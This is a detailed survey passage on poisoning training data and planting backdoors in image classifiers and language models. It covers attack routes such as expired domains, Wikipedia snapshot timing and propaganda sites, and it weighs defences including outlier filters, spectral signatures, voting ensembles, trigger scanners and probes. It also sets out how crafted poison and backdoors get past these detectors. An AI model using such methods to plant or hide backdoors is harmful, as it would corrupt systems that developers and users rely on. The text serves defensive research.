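An insider with access to the finished dataset is in the strongest position, because their poisoned examples don't have to get through collection or filtering. MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers both an intruder who gains this access and an attacker who works through a supplier. Another entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers an attacker who releases a new dataset, or an altered copy of an existing open one, for developers to download.

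An attacker needs no special access to post poisoned comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and replaced the comments in the copies with short poisoned text, without posting anything on live sites. They then applied the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset.

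Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set, the number that worked in the pre-training study, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of them would have a comment section.

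The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve, since it assumes that every site with comments accepts the attacker's comment and that no moderator deletes it. The planted comments also averaged only about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the pre-training study averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents, and may not be enough to poison a model.

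Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. This text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens and shifted the models' preferences in the intended direction. Clean instruction tuning then removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

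Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as text meant to teach a gibberish response. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning of a fluent false sentence.

Some content on a web page never reaches the dataset. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements don't appear in the extracted text, so they are not a workable way to poison it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China websites, are also missing. The sites load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages.

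### Links whose content changes

Large image datasets are often published as lists of links with captions, without the images themselves, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its links deliver.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million images. Collecting COYO-700M had taken nearly a year, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that would have cost less than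 $1,000 in total.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few of the expired domains and logged the requests, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are in the published list, so the buyer needs images whose existing captions suit the attack. The researchers found enough of them on domains costing no more than $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, the poisoned data made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

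A dataset's maintainer can guard against changed images by publishing a cryptographic hash with each link. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and a secure one makes it impractical to create a different file with the same code. The developer computes the hash of each downloaded image and discards the image if its hash doesn't match the published one. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared still came without hashes.

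Checking hashes can discard usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing also alter an image's hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who checked hashes would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. A looser kind of hash that tolerates small changes would save many of them, but an attacker could craft an image to match it. A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, so images that were poisoned from the start will pass.

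### Edits made just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before then, the bad edit stays in the published copy. Carlini and colleagues found that the schedule was regular enough for an outsider to predict roughly when each article would be copied. They use the term frontrunning for making a malicious edit just before that time.

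Researchers used 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. They made no edits themselves. The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing, but it leaves out limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on abusive accounts, which the researchers expect would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

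How much poisoning Wikipedia matters depends on its share of the training set. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but Graf and colleagues estimate that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 training set. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3, although a backdoor may need only a small number of poisoned documents.

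One defense is to hold back each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about half of the edits they eventually revert within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore leave a fifth as many of these edits as a five-minute delay. The other defense is to copy articles in random order. If a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and copying takes 24 hours, the chance of copying the article during that time is 2.5/24, or about 10%. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

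Both repairs depend on editors noticing the change. An attacker can make that less likely by choosing an article that few people watch, or by writing something false that looks correct. Pages on the open web usually have no editor and no trusted original from which to compute a hash.

### The guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It relies heavily on Carlini and colleagues' work and calls both attacks viable threats that require little sophistication.

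For lists of links, the agencies recommend hashes for developers to check when they download the data, and regular checks by the maintainer. For collections such as Wikipedia, they recommend random or delayed snapshots and tell developers to use only copies that a trusted party has verified. They quote the 6.5% estimate but omit the researchers' warning that a real attacker would probably achieve less.

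The advice on general web crawls is less definite. The agencies suggest accepting a piece of data only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them. If an organisation can't check such data properly, they advise against using it until some system for establishing trust exists. Following this advice strictly would rule out web crawls for many smaller developers.

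The agencies want developers to protect data from insiders and intruders by keeping it in a digitally signed database that records every change, and to abort training if the signature check fails. They say user feedback needs the same protection as other training data. For bought datasets and models, they suggest that customers consider requiring a certificate that the product contains no known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign this certificate, because it covers only known problems.

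The agencies also suggest countering false information by adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This makes sense because accurate text contradicts the false claims, but it would do little against a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed later that year.

### Tay and VirusTotal

The attacks on LAION and Wikipedia data were demonstrations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay did post offensive tweets to the public, but it is less clear that poisoned training data caused them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users obtained some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay produced others without being told what to write. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not identify.

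According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's catalogue, the repeated messages skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then used the same language unprompted with other people. This would explain the tweets that nobody dictated. But Microsoft's explanation, as reported at the time, doesn't confirm this account, so poisoning is a plausible but unproven cause of Tay's behaviour.

The catalogue, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, also lists a 2020 incident on VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to turn one file into many variants, which arrived within a short time. Some of the variants couldn't run but still received the family's label. The misleading samples had entered the kind of shared collection used to train malware detectors, but the summary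 includes no measurement of the effect on any detector's performance.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers who suspect that the sites exist mainly to influence language models call the practice "LLM grooming".

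*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

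NewsGuard's summary says that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests pages that a chatbot finds by searching when it answers a question. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the finding as one about training data. The audit can't establish that the training data was affected, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article published yesterday without any change to its parameters.

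Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both NewsGuard's numbers and its interpretation of them. They criticise the audit for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

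Only 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Separately, 34 answers (8%) referred to Pravda sites, and just four of these used the links to support a false claim. All 34 came from narrow prompts, with 14 answering NewsGuard's questions and 20 answering questions the researchers had modelled on specific Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such references. The researchers attribute these results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly poor ones.

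The study gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users see Pravda's claims in a third of answers, but it is less convincing as evidence against deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda across all kinds of prompts, but an attacker might well concentrate on topics where nobody contradicts the claims. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. They also call the study preliminary, and its 416 answers to 13 prompts are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different prompts would be.

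Neither study separates what a chatbot learned in training from what it found by searching. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by examining a model that has no search function.

DFRLab's 2026 audit found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Russia-linked Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Developers who train on Common Crawl could therefore include these articles in their training data unless they filter them out first. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data. Pravda content may still reach a filtered training set indirectly, because DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites as sources.

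DFRLab then looked for signs of such material in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. It gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether the model reproduced the rest. This test couldn't reveal much about Pravda, since the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

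This is strong evidence that the RT article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model treats the story as true or would repeat it to someone who asked about the laboratories. It also doesn't show that RT published the article to influence a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or they may have appeared in the training data too few times for the model to memorise them.

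DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 documents are enough. That number comes from a backdoor experiment, but Pravda's articles contain no trigger, so their share of the text on a topic probably matters more than their number. The 40,000 articles could still have an effect on obscure topics or in languages with little other text.

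The agencies' advice to trust what appears on many websites also has a weakness. The network's stories could pass that test because about 150 sites republish them.

### How often attacks happen

*Data poisoning*, an overview by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the analyst reports and surveys the company checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. The company cites two developments as evidence that the threat is no longer theoretical. The first is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in a popular repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Such malware attacks the computers of people who download it, and its discovery does not show that anyone corrupted a training set. The second is a 2025 experiment in which researchers themselves replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens.

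Lists of incidents often mix attacks with research. INSS (2026), a memo from an Israeli security institute, includes four prominent "real-world" cases: Tay, the Pravda network, the work on LAION and Wikipedia, and a 2018 study involving the drug warfarin. The last two are research studies. MITRE's catalogue is more careful and, according to PromptRiskDB, lists split-view poisoning as an exercise. None of the 2025 and 2026 cases described here demonstrates that an attacker's data entered a training set and changed the resulting model's behaviour.

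Measurements of suspicious content can't establish how often poisoning attacks occur. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in one language, Uyghur. That could strongly influence a model, but a government that publishes news isn't necessarily trying to poison training data, so the figure measures exposure to state media, not attacks.

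Carlini and colleagues searched for real uses of the expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed owners and now delivered different images. In the 2018 dataset, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The search covered one attack method in two datasets, and for LAION-400M it ended in August 2022.

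## Finding and removing poison and backdoors

Developers can't vouch for everyone who contributes to their data, so many try to filter out poison before training. According to ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of AI trustworthiness from two international standards organisations, proper filtering can catch anomalous training data. That helps only if the poison is anomalous in a way the filter measures. Nelson and colleagues' filter, for example, could not tell their imaginary contractor's poisoned spam from ordinary spam.

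### Outlier filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters. Each filter gives every training example a score for how unusual it is, and the developer discards the highest-scoring ones, for instance the top 5% of each class. The filters differ in what they count as unusual:

- a long distance from the centre of the example's class
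- a long distance from that centre along the line that joins the two class centres
- a high loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included
- a large component outside the few directions in which most of the data varies
- a long distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

These filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried, so filtering does stop an attacker who doesn't plan for it. The researchers then designed three attacks to get past the filters.

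The nearest-neighbour filter is easy to evade. It discards a single false example placed far from the rest of the data, but if the attacker puts six copies in the same spot, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and all six pass. A few added examples hardly move a class centre, so the attacker needs a different approach to get past filters based on centres. The researchers added the filter's rule to the attacker's two-level problem as a constraint, so that the search considers only examples the filter would accept. To speed up the search, they first chose bad parameters that still fit the training data well, then looked for examples that would lead training to those parameters. The resulting poison can have a low loss, so discarding high-loss examples doesn't remove it.

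With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the filtering of the training data. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. Both models were linear classifiers, and the attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general, so we can conclude little from these results about backdoors in deep networks. The results show that a data filter's success against old attacks is poor evidence that it will stop one designed to evade it.

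### Spectral signatures

A backdoor trigger may be a single pixel, which barely changes an image's distance from anything. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in the features that a trained network computes instead. A network that has learned the backdoor must represent the trigger strongly enough to change its answer, and this sets the poisoned images apart. Their method has five steps:

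1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of every example, using one of the network's last layers, and subtract the average $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$ and discard those with the highest scores. The number discarded is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.
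5. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The direction $v$ tends to point at the poison because a separate group adds variance along the line between the two groups. Suppose 5% of the examples with a given label are poisoned, both groups have variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 12 units apart. The variance along the line between the centres is then

$$1+0.05\times 0.95\times 12^2\approx 7.8$$

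while in every direction at right angles to it the variance is still 1. The overall average lies 0.6 units from the clean centre and 11.4 from the poisoned one. A typical poisoned example therefore scores about 130, while even a clean example three standard deviations out scores at most 13.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images to one class, each with a trigger and a false label. The table shows four of their runs.

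| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left after filtering | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed 57 poisoned images in the first run, too few to plant the backdoor again. A filter can therefore succeed without catching every poisoned example, provided it leaves fewer than the attack needs. The loss of clean data was tolerable. A developer who expects up to 250 poisoned images and doesn't know which class is affected would discard 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 of about 50,000. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

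The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only if the groups are far enough apart. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the clean and poisoned centres, the condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The centres must be at least 11 standard deviations apart when the poisoned share is 5%, and 77 when it is 0.1%. The method may still work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the researchers did not try to find the smallest possible constant. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is still a concern for large models. If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, the poisoned share shrinks as the training set grows, and the guarantee requires a wider separation.

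An attacker can also keep the groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the filter to classes that each contained 100 poisoned images with labels that look correct. The filter flagged 135 images per class but caught none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in its best test. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The researchers had also made the filter's task easier by specifying which class was poisoned.

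ISO/IEC TR 24028's claim therefore holds for carelessly made poison and many simple backdoors, but not for examples designed to pass the filter. The same doubt applies to newer uses of the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack configuration tested had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

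### Partition and vote

Another approach leaves the poison in the data and limits the effect each poisoned example can have. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. Each input then gets the label that the most models predict. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example can't move the others to different parts.

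Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "stop sign" and 15 vote "speed limit". An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the 20-vote gap by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Nine added examples can at most narrow the result to 26 to 24, which leaves the answer unchanged. A tenth can at most force a tie at 25 each.

In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. The answer can't change if the attacker adds or deletes at most

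$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

examples. The classes are numbered, and ties go to the lower number. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise, so in the example $\bar\rho$ is 9 or 10. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part. A margin that allows nine additions therefore allows only four alterations.

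This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like and however clever the attacker is. It also covers backdoors. If the vote on an input with a trigger is lopsided enough, the models would have given the same answer without the poison. The developer must assume a limit on how many examples are poisoned, but doesn't need to know which ones or what the trigger is.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of additions or deletions at which the method still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

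| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On CIFAR-10, using more models reduces the protection, because the models become too inaccurate to agree. Nine examples are 0.018% of that training set and far fewer than the 75 falsely labelled images that Tsipras and colleagues needed for an effective backdoor. The vote is also only 70% accurate, while Tran and colleagues got 92–93% from a single network of a different design.

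*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested these defenses on a harder task, with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. One network was right 52.5% of the time, but a vote of 16 networks was right only 18.3% of the time. Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower because it had less to learn, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

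Voting can also help when there is far more poison than the guarantee covers. With 16 networks, no guarantee can exceed eight poisoned images. When Wang and Feizi added 1,281 images with a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against a single network and 0.4% of the time against the vote. Each of the 16 networks received only about 80 poisoned images, too few to learn such a faint trigger. When the trigger was a large, obvious patch, the same number of poisoned images succeeded 99% of the time against both.

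Extending the guarantee to language models looks impractical. Ruling out any effect from 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models, even if they all voted the same way. If those models split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, each would get 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.

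*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee of partition and vote by letting each example contribute to several models in a controlled way. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the amount of poison any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples the task requires. If this unproven conjecture is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible, and large gains would have to come from models that need less data.

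### Searching an image classifier for its trigger

A company that downloads a finished model may have no training data to filter, but it can still search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, measures how much an image has to change before the model assigns it to a given class. Making a model classify every image as a "speed limit" sign normally requires changing a large area of each image, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has trained the model to choose that class whenever the patch is present.

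*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the method in two steps. For each class $c$, the program first computes the smallest change that sends all the test images to that class. It then compares the sizes $s_c$ of these changes to find an outlier:

$$\text{anomaly index}_c=\frac{|s_c-m|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-m|}$$

Here $m$ is the median of all the sizes. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An unusually small change with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

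Suppose a model has ten classes, and the required changes cover 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84 pixels for nine of them but only 12 for the tenth. The median is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. The tenth class has an index of $59/(1.4826\times 7)$, or about 5.7, while no other class exceeds 1.3.

*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) gives a class above the threshold a 95% chance of being an outlier, which is different from its chance of having a backdoor. If the sizes of the changes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of a change small enough to give an index above 2. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 20% for a model with ten classes and over 60% for one with 43, like the German traffic signs. The true rate depends on how the sizes vary in practice, so a user would have to measure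 it on models known to be clean.

The search also assumes that one small change sends every image to a single class. Gu and colleagues' network that added one to every digit with the trigger doesn't fit this pattern. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* reports a highest index of 1.65 for an attack with several target classes and 0.81 for another version, so Neural Cleanse judged both models clean. On a second dataset, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged a model but failed to reconstruct the real triggers. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* likewise found almost the same index for clean and backdoored models on two of three datasets, and a value below the threshold on the third. Both papers tested their own new attacks, so their results show that a backdoor can evade Neural Cleanse but don't measure how often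 it misses ordinary ones.

### Scanners for language models

A language model has no short list of classes to try, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible triggers of just three tokens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search using three properties of the backdoored models its researchers examined.

Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers prompted a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often produced fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger's tokens almost independently of the rest, and its output becomes much less random if the backdoor has a fixed response. An approximate trigger often works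 too. For example, if the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the first few letters may be enough.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, scores them on the three properties and returns a ranked list. It needs the model's parameters but no knowledge of the backdoor and no further training. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88%) and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. It also reports that, for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models.

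Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a small false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If a site hosted 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean the scanner caught about nine of the ten but also flagged about 100 clean models. Only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

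The scanner depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples, which may not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling step, and its trigger was a manner of writing, whereas Microsoft's method looks for strings. The result still suggests that such a scanner could miss the implicit triggers that are also hardest for a data filter to spot. Microsoft lists missed backdoors among the scanner's limitations and advises using it as one part of a broader defence.

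Approximate triggers seem to be common elsewhere. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In such cases a tester doesn't have to guess the exact string, but some triggers are narrow, like the one in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

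A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running, using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which such probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers built them from general examples that did not contain the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored these models for study, so the result may not hold against an attacker who trains the model to evade a probe. A probe that detects only harmful requests could also fail, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports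 that a trigger makes the model's internal numbers for a harmful request much like those for a harmless one.

### Repair

Removing the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair, but the developer must first find those examples and then train the model a second time. A developer who has reconstructed a trigger can use a method that takes less computation. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes how the user of Neural Cleanse adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains the model a little further on them.

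The "blue harvest" spam filter shows why this works when ordinary clean data doesn't. Suppose the weight on the phrase is 8, so the filter gives spam with the phrase a 98% probability of being legitimate. Ordinary clean emails don't change that weight because they don't contain the phrase, but a correctly labelled spam email with the phrase produces a gradient of 0.98 for the weight, so training lowers it. If each of these emails lowers the weight by a tenth of its gradient and the other weight stays fixed, about 50 emails bring the probability down to 50%, and about 85 more bring it to 12%.

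Souly and colleagues also corrected the behaviour directly by fine-tuning against the German response. General safety training is less dependable. Microsoft notes that several kinds failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results for targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

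Pruning removes parts of the network. In fine-pruning, the developer runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest. In the spam filter, pruning would delete the weight on the phrase and remove the backdoor completely. Pruning should also work on networks with separate trigger neurons, like Gu and colleagues'. The fine-tuning is meant to deal with neurons that serve both clean and triggered inputs.

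Language models may be harder to prune because, as Lasnier and colleagues found, the backdoor can share components with normal behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with triggers that make them switch language. It broke their internal activity into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the response, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working. Removing certain other features, from the main stream of information between layers, did suppress it. The researchers found all of these features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, which a developer can't do for a suspected backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

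### Two limits of principle

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Like most proofs in cryptography, theirs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

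One type of backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the model. If an input contains a valid signature, hidden in small changes to its values, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But someone who can inspect the parameters might notice the signature check.

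Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the model's parameters and training data, but the researchers prove this only for certain fairly simple kinds of model. In one of these, training begins by drawing random numbers and then fits only the last layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model as usual on clean data. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

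In both constructions the attacker controls the training, like the outside company in the BadNets experiments. The proofs don't show that someone who can only add examples to a training set could do the same. But they mean that a customer can't rely on tests of a finished model from an untrusted supplier, however good the tests are. Developers who train the model and draw the random numbers themselves avoid these particular attacks.

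*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without further assumptions about the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. This limit does apply to poisoned training data, and more computing power would not overcome it. For example, a grocer called Blue Harvest might send newsletters that read like spam but that customers have asked for. A training set might contain 100 of them, correctly labelled "legitimate". An attacker who wanted "blue harvest" as the trigger could have added the same 100 emails. The two training sets would be identical, so no algorithm given only the data could tell which one contains an attack. Kearns and Li used a similar pair of situations in their proof.

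Every detection method therefore relies on an assumption about how poison differs from ordinary data. Spectral signatures work only if the poisoned examples form a distinct group, and Neural Cleanse only if the trigger is an unusually small change that works on every image. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one whose examples have the most influence on the model's answers. Their detector relies on this, but an attacker might choose a weaker trigger, and a natural feature might be stronger. The developer could tell whether the 100 emails were poison only by looking outside the training set, for instance by finding out who sent them.

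## How standards define these attacks, tested on hard cases

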